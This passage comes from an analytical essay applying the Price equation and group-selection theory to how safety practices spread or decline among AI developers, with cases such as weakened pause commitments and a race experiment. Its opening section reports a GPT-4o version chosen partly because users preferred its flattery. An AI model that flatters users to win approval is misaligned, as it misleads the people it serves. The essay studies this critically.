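Here Σpz is the expected score of the deployed version and z̄ is the average score of the candidates. Once OpenAI chose HH, p was 1 for HH and 0 for every other candidate, so the covariance equals z_HH − z̄.

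The candidates may also have differed, on average, from the version they were meant to replace. The total change at launch is

z_HH − z_GG = (z_HH − z̄) + (z̄ − z_GG)

The first bracket measures selection among the candidates. The second measures revision, which is the effect of the new training on the candidates as a group. If engineers gave every candidate the thumbs-up signal, its effect belongs in the second bracket, but if they gave it to only some, part of the effect belongs in the first. It is unclear from the published accounts whether every candidate had the signal.

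Suppose GG scored 0.75 and five candidates scored 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.50. Their average is 0.68. If the company deploys the one with 0.50, selection contributes −0.18 and revision −0.07. A rule that blocks every candidate below 0.65 would limit the selection part to −0.03 at worst, but it would not change the revision part. If training had pushed all five below 0.65, the company would have nothing to release until it trained a candidate that passed.

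To do this calculation for the real launch, we would need several numbers that neither account gives:

- The sycophancy score of each candidate, including the rejected ones. HH may have been no more flattering than the other finalists, in which case selection did nothing and training did everything.
- The number of candidates. "Many" and "a handful" aren't enough to calculate an average.
- How strongly users preferred HH, and how much more often they came back.
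- Each candidate's chance of deployment. A single launch shows which candidate won, but estimating how much flattery helps a candidate to win would take a record of many launches.

My guess would be that selection was negative, if only because flattery is the kind of thing people reward in a short comparison.

The teams that investigated afterwards also blamed HH's own recipe, which had given too much weight to conversations users liked. If that is right, resisting flattery was a safety practice that put a model at a disadvantage.

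Later events at OpenAI fit this reading. GPT-5 became the default model in August 2025. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

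However, HH's popularity in the A/B test didn't last after its release. The users who complained may not have been typical, but OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. A version that avoids flattery could lose users in its first week but gain them over a year. To test this, OpenAI would have to keep similar groups of users on different versions for months and count how many stayed.

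HH was the default for about four days, and GG was the default before and after, so an annual calculation that compares the start and end of the year would show no change.

### Competition for staff, computing power and testing time

Projects inside a developer also compete. Like a developer in its market, a safety project can grow and still lose share. Suppose safety projects get 10% of a company's computing power, and a year later the company has doubled its computing power and gives them 8%. They have 60% more computing power than before, but their growth factor is 0.8. If z is 1 for safety projects and 0 for all others, the within-developer selection term is −0.02.

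The accounts of the GPT-4o episode contain hints of such competition but no budget figures. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that research part of its launch process. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for signs of psychological distress. The product team had been tracking since early 2023 how often people used ChatGPT, which Turley recalled as controversial at the time. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success. Safety work may have lost out to work on growth, but a test for a new problem can also arrive late because nobody has yet worked out how to build it.

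The Code Orange could have affected the inside term through selection, if managers moved people from safety projects to projects meant to attract users, or through revision, if teams kept the same people but took on a new goal.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company to disclose the timing of outside tests relative to its own staff's use of a model. OpenAI said its staff used models broadly for a period before outside testing finished. This timing matters for dangers that arise before release.

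Several companies have promised resources for safety without naming an amount. Under Meta's framework, the chief AI officer will ensure that the director of alignment and risk has enough people, money and computing power. Anthropic makes its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its main safety policy, responsible for allocating sufficient resources. Z.ai told the institute that its safety centre has at least ten technical staff, but calculating a growth factor would also require the size of the whole company and both figures from an earlier date.

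### Four developers weaken their pause commitments

Changes to companywide policies count as revision. The most important recent example is four leading developers weakening or dropping commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous, which the Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026.

| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later version | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind capabilities (2023) | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead (February 2026) | Pausing alone could make the world less safe |
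| OpenAI | Deploy only models with a risk of "medium" or below after safeguards | Halt development at the "Critical" level until it has specified safeguards, but possibly adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones (April 2025) | Rivals' conduct, which is a condition in the text |
| Google DeepMind | Put deployment or development on hold | A plan that "may involve" a hold, then no commitment (latest version April 2026) | None in the institute's account |
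| Meta | Stop development at the "Critical" level | "Develop with Mitigations" (April 2026) | None in the institute's account |

Under its exception, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only if it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm doesn't increase, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic has explained its decision at the greatest length, giving three reasons (Anthropic, 2026). First, it found its danger thresholds ambiguous in practice. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, the safeguards needed for much more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for model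 weights "currently not possible".

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July attributes the company's weaker commitment to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore weakened its commitment in anticipation of a loss, even though it had found its existing safeguards affordable.

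Outsiders have been more critical. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that the Wall Street Journal's explanation, competitive pressure, is oversimplified but not wrong. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the update the most significant in the policy's history. One of the institute's reviewers said Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns, so severe criticism was to be expected, but the changes in wording do appear in the companies' own documents.

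We can apply the partition to this trait for Anthropic and OpenAI, using the same revenue shares as before. Let z be 1 for a developer whose commitment to pause doesn't depend on its rivals, and 0 otherwise. In mid-2025 Anthropic scored 1, based on its own description of its earlier policy, and OpenAI scored 0, because it had added its exception that April. By mid-2026 both scored 0.

Between-developer term = 0.341 × (1 − 0) = +0.341

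Inside term = 0.619 × (0 − 1) = −0.619

The share of revenue going to a developer with such a commitment fell from 27.8% to zero. This fits the pattern in the hypothesis, a gain between developers and a loss inside them, although the loss is larger.

The size of the between-developer term is partly an artefact, because the term counts all of Anthropic's growth during the year as growth for the commitment, including growth after Anthropic gave it up on 24 February. Splitting the year at that date removes the later growth. Anthropic's share of the two companies' revenue was 30% at the start of 2026 and about 55% in early April. If its share in late February was in that range, the between-developer term was from +0.02 to +0.27 and the inside term from −0.30 to −0.55.

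This is also a change in what the developers promised, and their behaviour may not have changed with it. Other parts of the policies improved in the meantime. Anthropic promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its own procedures, and Meta added loss of control over AI to the risks it assesses. Improvements like these explain how Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks could rise in the same year.

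### An experiment on falling behind

The reasons are missing or brief for three of the four developers, and a company's stated reason may not be its real one. An experiment can at least show how people behave when pressure from a rival is explicit.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired people recruited online as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

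Only winners could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. A winner's risk was proportional to the fraction of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The average earnings of players who never change their choice follow from these rules:

| | Against a rival who is always safe | Against a rival who is always unsafe |
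|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe, 10% maximum risk | 109 | 61 |
| Always unsafe, 60% maximum risk | 49 | 27 |
| Always unsafe, 90% maximum risk | 12 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a player choosing between being safe and being unsafe earns more by being unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the player earns more by matching the rival. A safe player therefore has a reason to become unsafe once the rival does, even if both would earn more by staying safe.

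The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both were wrong. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task also didn't predict their choices.

The findings about rivals come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's choice in the previous round. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the log-odds of an unsafe choice were 0.607 to 0.863 higher, depending on the statistical model. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that means choosing it 65% to 70% of the time.

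The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the log-odds of an unsafe choice by 0.296 (p = 0.048). For a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level, being one step behind would raise that chance to about 57%. But this result isn't statistically significant unless the model includes the player's first-round choice. The estimates also imply that the effect reverses after a player chooses Unsafe, with players who were further ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

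Even the rival's influence is uncertain, because some pairs may have been more reckless than others. One player's choices would then predict the other's even if neither was reacting to the other. In a model that allows for such differences between pairs, the coefficient for the rival's last choice drops to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han say their estimates are associations and don't isolate cause and effect.

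The players were also in a very different position from executives. They had a few pounds at stake, faced a single rival, and risked only their own winnings, whereas a developer's mistakes can hurt the public. The experiment supports the idea that people tend to match a careless rival, and gives some support to the idea that they take more risks when behind. It can't show how strongly either tendency applies at Google or Meta.

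### Competition that moves no market share

If a developer drops a safety practice because a rival did, competition between developers caused the change. The change still belongs entirely to the within-developer term, because the Price equation separates changes by where they happen, not by their cause. If two developers match each other's cuts and both keep their customers, the between-developer term is zero.

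Suppose developers A and B each have half the market, with trait values of 0.8 and 0.4. A expects to lose a fifth of its customers to B if it keeps its trait value at 0.8. Its share would then drop to 40%, and the between-developer term would be −0.1 × 0.4, or −0.04. If A instead cuts its trait value to 0.4 and keeps its customers, the between-developer term is zero and the inside term is −0.5 × 0.4, or −0.20. The between-developer term then doesn't reflect the pressure from B, and the industry's average falls five times as far as it would have if A had accepted the loss.

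This bears on Anthropic's argument for weakening its commitment. Anthropic predicts a negative between-developer term if it pauses alone, and accepts a negative inside term to avoid it. Let q be the careful developer's share, L the share it would lose by holding firm, and G the gap between its trait value and its rivals'. Holding firm lowers the industry's average by L × G. Cutting its own trait value by d, and so keeping its share, lowers the average by q × d. The cut does less damage only if

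d < G × L/q

If pausing would cause a developer to lose half its share, it can justify giving up less than half of its lead in safety to avoid that loss, at least on this measure. Dropping to its rivals' level of safety can never be better for the average than keeping its own, because no developer can lose more share than it has.

Anthropic could fairly reply that the average leaves out much of what it cares about. A developer that stays at the frontier can do safety research that others use and press governments to adopt rules that bind all developers. Those benefits would appear, if at all, as later improvements inside other companies. But they are harder to verify than a pause, and any developer could cite them to excuse almost any weakening of its safety practices.

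### Copying and the law

A developer can also improve its rivals' safety practice by example. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, hoping to start what it calls a race to the top. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies later built filters like its own against biological weapons. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind did copy Anthropic, the rise in their trait values would count as revision within each company, since it didn't require Anthropic to gain customers. Imitation also makes developers more alike, which leaves less variation for competition between them to act on.

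Anthropic has a stake in this account, and companies facing the same risks might have written similar policies anyway. Companies might also have weakened their policies without copying each other. OpenAI added its exception for rivals' conduct ten months before Anthropic weakened its commitment, so it can't have been copying that change. Six weeks after Anthropic's change, Meta removed its promise to stop. Meta may have been imitating Anthropic, but six weeks is a short time for a large company to rewrite a safety framework, so it may have started earlier.

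Laws work in a similar way. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, explain how they apply safeguards, and review the framework at least once a year. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice that sets out how to meet their legal duties. The Future of Life Institute observes that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

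A law that raises every developer's trait value equally raises the inside term by the same amount. A law that affects only developers without a framework may raise the average much less. Mistral had at most 0.9% of revenue in the earlier calculation, so if European rules led it to publish a framework, the share of revenue going to developers with one would rise by at most 0.9 percentage points. That gain might still matter a great deal if the danger comes from the least careful developer rather than the average one.

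A legal duty can also affect selection inside a company. Under the European code, people responsible for managing serious risks should have appropriate staff, money and computing power. A company that met this duty by giving its safety projects a larger share of its budget would raise the within-developer selection term. If it instead added a safety check to every existing project, it would raise the revision term.

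Legal requirements and voluntary promises can move in opposite directions at the same company. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework, last updated in March 2026, that covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its voluntary policy, which it weakened in February 2026, covers neither. The state laws require developers to describe their thresholds but largely let them choose what those are. Safety would therefore appear to improve if the trait measured is whether a developer has a published framework, but to decline if it is whether the developer has made an unconditional promise to pause.

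### The records that would split the term

Developers could calculate both parts of the inside term from records that they probably keep already, at least in part:

| Record | What the calculation needs from it |
|---|---|
| Test logs | Scores for every candidate, including rejected ones, and repeat scores for released versions on the same test |
| Launch decisions | Which candidates the company compared, the user-test results, staff objections and the reason for the choice |
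| Use by model version | Each version's share of tokens or users at the start and end of the period |
| Computing power and staff by project | Each project's share at both dates, and whether people moved or projects changed their goals |
| Policy changes | The date and stated reason, with any law or rival's policy that the company considered |

The logs have to identify the exact version. GPT-4o kept its name through at least five major updates in its first year, so if the logs recorded only the model name, GG and HH would appear to be the same product.

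An invented developer shows what the records would add. It has three versions and keeps a constant share of the industry:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Company average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use at the start | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Share of use at the end | 20% | 30% | 50% | |
| Safety score at the start | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Safety score at the end | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.72 |

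An outsider would see only a small decline of 0.04 in the company's average safety. The records show that users' move from version 1 to version 3, the least safe version, lowered the average by 0.12, while engineers' improvements to versions 2 and 3 raised it by 0.08. Management could respond by making version 1 cheaper or by concentrating safety work on version 3, but would have no reason to choose either from the average alone.

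Some of these records may soon be easier to collect. Anthropic plans to centralise logs of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. Developers that sign the European code must document important decisions about risk, keep the documents for at least ten years and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. Few companies would publish their logs, because the logs would reveal unreleased models and business plans. But a developer could publish just the selection and revision terms for a few agreed tests, and let an auditor check them against the logs.

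## How variance between developers sets the balance

In the example of developers A and B, halving the benefit of a good safety record made the practice decline across the industry instead of spread. Making A and B more alike would have had the same effect, even if the benefits and drawbacks had stayed the same.

### The condition for a costly practice to spread

The derivation here follows two anthropologists, Beheim and Bell, in *Supplementary Materials for "Why Cultural Distance Can Promote — or Impede — Group-Beneficial Outcomes"*. Each variant's use multiplies over the period by

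g = g₀ + bZ − cz

where z is the variant's trait value and Z is its developer's average. The benefit, b, is what the developer's average safety adds to the growth of all its variants. The cost, c, falls only on variants that carry the practice. In the example g₀ was 1, b was 2 and c was 0.5.

These multipliers are growth factors before division by the industry's average multiplier, ḡ. If no variant changes its own trait value, the Price equation becomes

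ḡΔz̄ = Cov(G, Z) + E[Cov(g, z)]

A developer's own multiplier, G, is the average over its variants, or g₀ + (b − c)Z. The first term is therefore (b − c) times the variance between developers. Inside one developer Z is the same for every variant, so only the cost makes their growth differ, and the second term is −c times the average variance within developers:

ḡΔz̄ = (b − c)V_between − cV_within

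The two variances add up to the total, V. Replacing V_within with V − V_between gives

ḡΔz̄ = bV_between − cV = V(bF − c)

where F is V_between divided by V, the fraction of all variance that lies between developers. Since ḡ and V are positive, the practice gains when bF is greater than c.

When A's safe share is 80% and B's is 20%, the average safe variant belongs to a developer with a safe share of 68%, because most safe variants are in A. The average unsafe variant belongs to a developer with a safe share of 32%, and F is the difference, 0.36. Multiplying F by a benefit of 2 gives safe variants a growth advantage of 0.72. This exceeds their cost of 0.5, so the industry's safe share rises from 50% to 53%.

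If the safe shares are instead 60% and 40%, the two figures are 52% and 48%, and F is 0.04. Safe variants then gain 0.08 but still lose 0.5, so the industry's safe share falls from 50% to 44%.

Hillis, Bell and colleagues (2017), in *Applying a cultural multilevel selection framework to the adoption of sustainable management*, give the condition in another form, in which the ratio of group benefit to individual cost must exceed (1 − F)/F. The two forms agree if "group benefit" means the net benefit, b − c. The practice gains when (b − c)V_between is greater than cV_within, and dividing both sides by cV_between gives

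(b − c)/c > (1 − F)/F

With the example's numbers, the left side is 3, so F must exceed 0.25. Using b alone would give a ratio of 4 and an incorrect threshold of 0.20.

### The same example over five periods

The condition covers one period, and growth during that period changes F. Running the 80/20 case forward with the same growth rule gives:

| End of period | A's share of all use | Safe share in A | Safe share in B | F | Industry's safe share |
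|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 80% | 20% | 0.36 | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 76% | 14% | 0.37 | 53% |
| 2 | 75% | 72% | 9% | 0.30 | 56% |
| 3 | 85% | 67% | 5% | 0.20 | 58% |
| 4 | 91% | 62% | 3% | 0.11 | 57% |
| 5 | 95% | 56% | 2% | 0.06 | 53% |

The industry's safe share rises for three periods. By then F has dropped below 0.25, and the share starts to fall. After a sixth period it would be 48%, lower than at the start.

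The variance between the two developers shrinks mostly because A takes over the market. With two developers, this variance is the product of their market shares times the square of the gap between their safe shares. The gap narrows only from 60 points at the start to 54 at the end, but the product of the market shares falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Once its rival has only 5% of the market, A has few customers left to win. Meanwhile, the safe share inside A falls faster over time, by 3.6 points in the first period and 6.1 in the fifth.

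Models of microbes show a similar rise and fall. In *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019), many small groups start with a few cells each, so some contain more cooperators than others by chance. The groups with more cooperators grow faster, which raises the cooperators' share of the total until selection within the groups lowers it again. According to *Evolutionary game theory in growing populations* (2010), this rise occurs only if selection within groups is fairly weak. When it is strong, cooperators die out before the faster growth of their groups can compensate.

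Powers, Heys and Watson (2012) explain in *How to Measure Group Selection in Real-world Populations* that the gain will last only if groups mix and form again from time to time, as they did in the bacteria experiment. Otherwise, the selfish type will eventually take over every group that contains it.

### What renews or erodes the variance

Without such mixing, new variance between AI developers has to come from other sources. The closest equivalent is a group of employees leaving to start a company. If a developer with a safe share of 50% split into one company with only safe variants and another with none, all of its internal variance would become variance between companies. Anthropic began somewhat similarly, when a group of OpenAI employees left to found it.

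Merging A and B at the start would have the opposite effect. The total variance would stay the same, but F would be zero. Safe variants would get the same benefit from the merged company's record as the others but would still have the disadvantage of their safety practices, so the safe share would fall from 50% to 43% in one period.

Other new developers can add variance if they are different enough and large enough. A developer that entered after the fifth period in the table, with the practice in everything it sold, would need about 30% of the market to bring F back to 0.25. One that never used the practice would need only about 23%, but it would also lower the industry's safe share from 53% to 41%, so a rise in F is not necessarily an improvement.

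Imitation reduces variance quickly because variance depends on the square of the gap between developers. If A and B each moved one-sixth of the way towards the industry average, their safe shares would be 75% and 25%. F would then fall to exactly 0.25, and any further convergence would turn the gain into a loss.

But the effect of copying depends on who copies whom. If B copied A completely at the start, F would be zero and the industry's safe share would jump to 80%. It would then fall along with A's, to 76%, 72%, 67%, 62% and 56%, but would stay higher in every period than it did under competition in the table. Variance between developers helps a costly practice spread through competition, but there is little reason to preserve the difference if the less careful developer is willing to copy the more careful one.

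Common rules work similarly. A rule requiring at least half of each developer's use to go to safe variants would raise the safe share from 20% to 50% at B and from 50% to 65% across the industry. F would drop to 0.10, so competition would no longer favour the practice, but the rule would stop the safe share from falling below 50% at either company.

Staff moves make developers more different when people leave a careless developer for a careful one because they care about safety, and more alike when people move at random and bring their habits with them. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* (Zhang and Perc, 2016) simulated random moves between groups whose members could contribute to a shared fund. Cooperation fell as each member's chance of moving to another group rose from 5% to 25% per generation.

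The simulation also suggests how variance can last. Contributions dropped from 0.5 to below 0.1 in the first 20 generations, then recovered to about 0.8, while the variance between groups rose from almost nothing to about 0.12 and stayed there. Most people ended up giving nothing unless the others in their group gave more than half on average. When Zhang and Perc allowed only unconditional strategies, contributions stayed near zero. A team that runs extra safety tests only if most other teams at its company do the same would be following a similar strategy, and such teams might preserve the differences between careful and careless companies. However, groups in the simulation fought one another, and the winners filled the losers' places with copies of themselves. The number of groups therefore never fell, whereas an AI developer that beats its rivals usually just gets bigger.

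### The variance between OpenAI and Anthropic

For OpenAI and Anthropic, the revenue-weighted variance in overall safety scores fell from about 0.058 in mid-2025 to 0.034 in mid-2026. It fell because the gap between their scores narrowed from 0.54 to 0.38, mostly because OpenAI's score improved, which is a different cause from the one in the five-period run. The narrower gap by itself would have roughly halved the variance. But Anthropic's share of their combined revenue also rose from 28% to 62%, which made the two companies closer in size and by itself would have raised the variance by about 18%.

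With a narrower gap between developers, future shifts in revenue share would change the average less. If another 34 points of revenue share moved to Anthropic, the between-developer term would be +0.13, compared with +0.18 for the year to mid-2026. All of the narrowing happened between July and December 2025, when the gap fell to 0.36. A change in the grading panel could account for part of it.

The change in variance also depends on which developers the analyst includes. If we add Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and fix all five companies' shares using the December 2025 estimates of computing power, the variance in scores rises over the same year, from 0.28 to 0.36. The rise is due to xAI, whose score fell by almost half. Without xAI, the variance falls from 0.26 to 0.19.

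These figures measure only the variance between developers, so they don't give us F, which also requires the variance among models or projects within each developer. We also don't have b and c for these companies, so we can't yet use the condition to determine whether a costly practice would spread among them.

### Estimating F from several models per developer

To estimate F, an analyst could give the same safety test to several models from each developer. If there are k models from each, let M_within be the average variance among models from the same developer, and let M_between be k times the variance of the developers' averages. The standard estimate is

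F = (M_between − M_within) / (M_between + (k − 1)M_within)

The subtraction is necessary because even identical developers would have somewhat different averages by chance when only a few models are drawn from each. In that case, M_between and M_within would be about equal, and the estimate would be close to zero.

Suppose three developers have average scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, based on four models each, and the variance among a developer's models is 0.0067. M_between is then 0.0933, which is 14 times M_within, and F is 13/17, or 0.76. That looks like strong evidence of large differences between developers, but the estimate has a very wide margin of error:

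| Developers | Models from each | Estimate of F | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.27 to 0.99 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.76 | 0.46 to 0.99 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.55 to 0.91 |

Testing ten times as many models from the same three companies helps much less than testing four models from each of twelve companies, but there may not be twelve comparable developers. The intervals treat the developers as a sample from a larger group and assume that their averages follow a bell curve. An analyst can ignore the error from having few developers when describing only these three companies over one past period, but not when forecasting or generalising to others.

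The estimate would be closer to the F in the condition if it weighted models by use, as the condition does, and corrected for noise in the test scores. The formula counts every model equally, but a developer's most popular model may account for nearly all of its use. Test scores also vary from one run to the next, which looks like a difference between models from the same developer and so lowers the estimate of F. Repeating each test would show how much of the variance is noise.

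Anthropologists have more practice at this kind of measurement. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) surveyed 759 people from four herding peoples in northern Kenya about 49 social norms, with roughly 50 or more from each clan sampled. Averaged over the norms, F was between 0.002 and 0.058 for pairs of clans or territorial sections within a people, and between 0.087 and 0.215 for pairs of peoples. The same norms can therefore give a small F or a fairly large one, depending on which groups the researcher compares. For AI, F could be much smaller between developers in one country than between countries.

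Averaging over many norms is a reasonable way to measure general cultural distance, but the condition for a particular practice to spread depends on the F for that practice. Two developers might differ greatly in how they test models for cyberattack skills but hardly at all in how they handle staff complaints.

### Forty-four practices among Californian winegrowers

Hillis and colleagues measured F separately for each of 44 ways of growing wine grapes with less harm to the environment. Some of these practices cost the grower money but benefit everyone nearby, so a grower who skips them can still enjoy cleaner water from the neighbours' efforts.

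The researchers used two surveys and 16 interviews. In 2010, 120 experts, including university researchers and vineyard consultants, rated each practice from 1 to 7 for its cost and financial benefit to the grower and its benefit to the environment. In 2011 and 2012, 822 growers and farm managers in Napa Valley, the Central Coast and Lodi reported which of the practices they used. The response rates were 43% and 39%. Hillis and colleagues suspect that people who care about the environment were more likely to answer, which would exaggerate how common the practices were.

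The net cost of a practice was its cost rating minus its financial benefit rating. Some practices paid for themselves, so they could spread without competition between regions. For the rest, F between regions determined how large the benefit had to be relative to the cost. Most practices had a low F, where small differences in F greatly change the required ratio. An F of 0.01 requires a net benefit 99 times the cost, 0.02 requires 49 times, and 0.10 requires 9 times. Many practices could therefore spread through competition between regions only if their benefits far exceeded their costs, while a few varied enough between regions to need only a modest advantage.

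The team couldn't check which practices met the condition. A rating of 6 isn't twice as much benefit as a rating of 3, so dividing one rating by another means little. The experts also rated benefits to the environment, whereas the b in the condition is the benefit to the group's own growth, and this difference matters even more for AI. A vineyard that emits less greenhouse gas helps the whole world, but doesn't help its region outcompete another. Likewise, a safeguard that prevents a disaster may be worth a great deal to the public but add nothing to b if the developer's rivals benefit just as much.

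The interviews and background knowledge of the industry suggested that regions stay different because soil and climate vary, a few well-connected advisers influence many growers in the same area, and regional groups promote local brands and certificates. A high F doesn't always reflect different attitudes, though. Machine harvesting varied greatly between regions, probably because Lodi's vineyards are flatter and larger and produce cheaper wine. AI developers could differ in the same way if, for example, one sells mainly to hospitals and another sells a chatbot to the public.

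The researchers found signs that practices moved between groups. Lodi's growers' association created a workbook for growers to assess their own environmental impact, and other regions used it as a model. Growers also moved from less successful wineries to more successful ones, some of which required certified grapes. Hillis and colleagues count both as group selection. In the partition used for AI developers, copying a workbook would count as revision, and only the growth of the more successful wineries would count towards the between-group term.

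The researchers don't claim to have shown that group selection was happening among the growers. Their data covered one period and didn't measure what each practice cost or earned for individual growers. A similar study of AI developers would need adoption figures from at least two dates and estimates of b and c in units of growth.

### When costs and benefits don't simply add up

The condition assumes that a practice puts its carrier at the same disadvantage whether or not others in the company use it. That may be wrong for many safety practices. The first team to run a new test has to build the tools, and later teams can reuse them.

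In the same supplement, Beheim and Bell allow for this by adding a term dZz to the growth rule, so that a safe variant gets an extra benefit when its developer's other variants are safe too. The practice then spreads if

F > (c − dz̄) / (b + d(1 − z̄))

If b is 2, c is 0.5 and d is 0.3, F must exceed 0.21 when 10% of the industry uses the practice, 0.16 when half does and 0.11 when 90% does. A practice of this kind becomes easier to sustain as it spreads, so we can't tell from a single measurement of F whether it will succeed unless we also know how common it is.

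A larger F still helps in that case. *Why cultural distance can promote* (Beheim and Bell, 2024) uses the same kind of model to show that a larger F can be a hindrance in others. One is complementarity, where different roles depend on each other. A whaling crew in Lamalera, Indonesia, needs a harpooner, a helmsman and someone to bail out the boat, and a crew of only harpooners would catch very little.

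Safety projects and product projects might depend on each other in a similar way, if safety staff are more useful where there are more products to check and products sell better when someone has checked them. Suppose the multiplier is 1 plus the company's product share for a safety project, and 1 plus its safety share for a product project. Each company grows fastest with an even mix. If safety projects make up 30% of both of two equally large companies, their share of the industry rises to 36% in one period. If they make up 60% of one company and none of the other, their industry share also starts at 30% but rises only to 34%. Concentrating the safety projects in one company makes F larger and slows progress towards an even mix.

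Shared standards can have the same problem. If teams benefit from reporting incidents in the same format as their colleagues, a company where most teams use a poor format has little reason to switch. When companies differ widely, the poor format can survive in some of them after most of the industry has switched to a better one.

The number of developers also limits F. Beheim and Bell point out that two groups can't reach a high F when a trait is very rare or very common. For two developers of equal size, F is largest when only one of them uses the practice. If the practice covers 10% of the industry, F can't exceed 0.11, and it can't exceed 0.25 until the practice covers a fifth. With the costs and benefits of A and B, a practice covering less than a fifth of the industry would decline however unevenly the two developers used it.

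F may also be insufficient if growth doesn't rise linearly with a developer's average safety. For instance, customers might reward only the safest company, or ignore safety until a developer falls below some minimum. An analyst would then need to know how average safety was distributed across all the developers.

### A model in which groups learn mostly from themselves

In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) examine how much contact between groups a beneficial practice can withstand. They study how people use AI in creative work. Some use it as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, while others use it as a substitute and let it produce most of the result.

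People in the model imitate the most skilled person available, with some error. Substitutes reduce this error more than complements do, so their users do better in the short run. But they also make everyone's results more alike, and fewer people surpass the person they learned from. In one comparison, a complement reduced the average error by 20% and the spread of results by 5%, while a substitute reduced both by 50%. A population that began with some substitute users was ahead at first, but one that began with complement users overtook it after 18 generations.

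When everyone could learn from everyone else, substitutes took over. The researchers then divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups. One started without AI, one with 10% complement users and one with 10% substitute users. People tended to copy the AI habits of more skilled people, whom they met mostly in their own group. In one illustrated run, 85% of these encounters were within a person's own group, and complements came to dominate all three groups. In a larger set of simulations, with different assumptions about how AI affects learning, complements spread across the population only when more than about 90% of encounters were within the group. Below that level, complements sometimes gained for a while by chance before substitutes displaced them.

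The boundary gives the complement group's slower advantage time to appear. The groups still need some contact, because otherwise people in one couldn't copy the better habit from the other.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that keeping organisations distinct and AI models diverse could help to align AI with people's long-term interests. But they acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support, and it holds AI's effect on learning fixed even though AI tools keep changing. The model's groups also don't grow or shrink in response to their members' skill. All of the change comes from people copying one another, so there is no between-group selection in the Price equation's sense.

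The model is still relevant to safety practices whose benefits take years to appear, such as research that makes later AI systems easier to control. A developer's teams might abandon such work if they mostly compared themselves with faster rivals. Written safety policies seem to spread easily between companies, since Anthropic says two rivals adopted frameworks like its own within months. Secret training methods may spread much more slowly. Nobody has measured what fraction of a developer's practices comes from rivals rather than its own staff, but a researcher could start by asking engineers at several companies where they first learned of each safety test they use.

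## Testing whether the two components reflect causes

Whether a costly practice spreads depends on b, the growth that a developer's average safety adds to all its variants. The between-developer term can be positive even when b is zero, so a positive term does not establish that b is positive.

### When the developer adds nothing

Suppose each variant's use multiplies by 1 + 0.5z over the period. Use of safe variants then multiplies by 1.5 and use of the others stays the same, whichever company owns them. A's safe share is 80%, so its total use multiplies by 1.4. B's is 20%, so its total use multiplies by 1.1. Each multiplier is 0.15 away from the average of 1.25, and each safe share is 0.3 away from the average of 0.5, so the covariance is +0.045. Dividing by the average multiplier converts the multipliers into growth factors and gives a between-developer term of +0.036.

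A gained share only because it held more of the faster-growing variants. If A had sold one of those variants to B on the first day, it would have grown just as fast.

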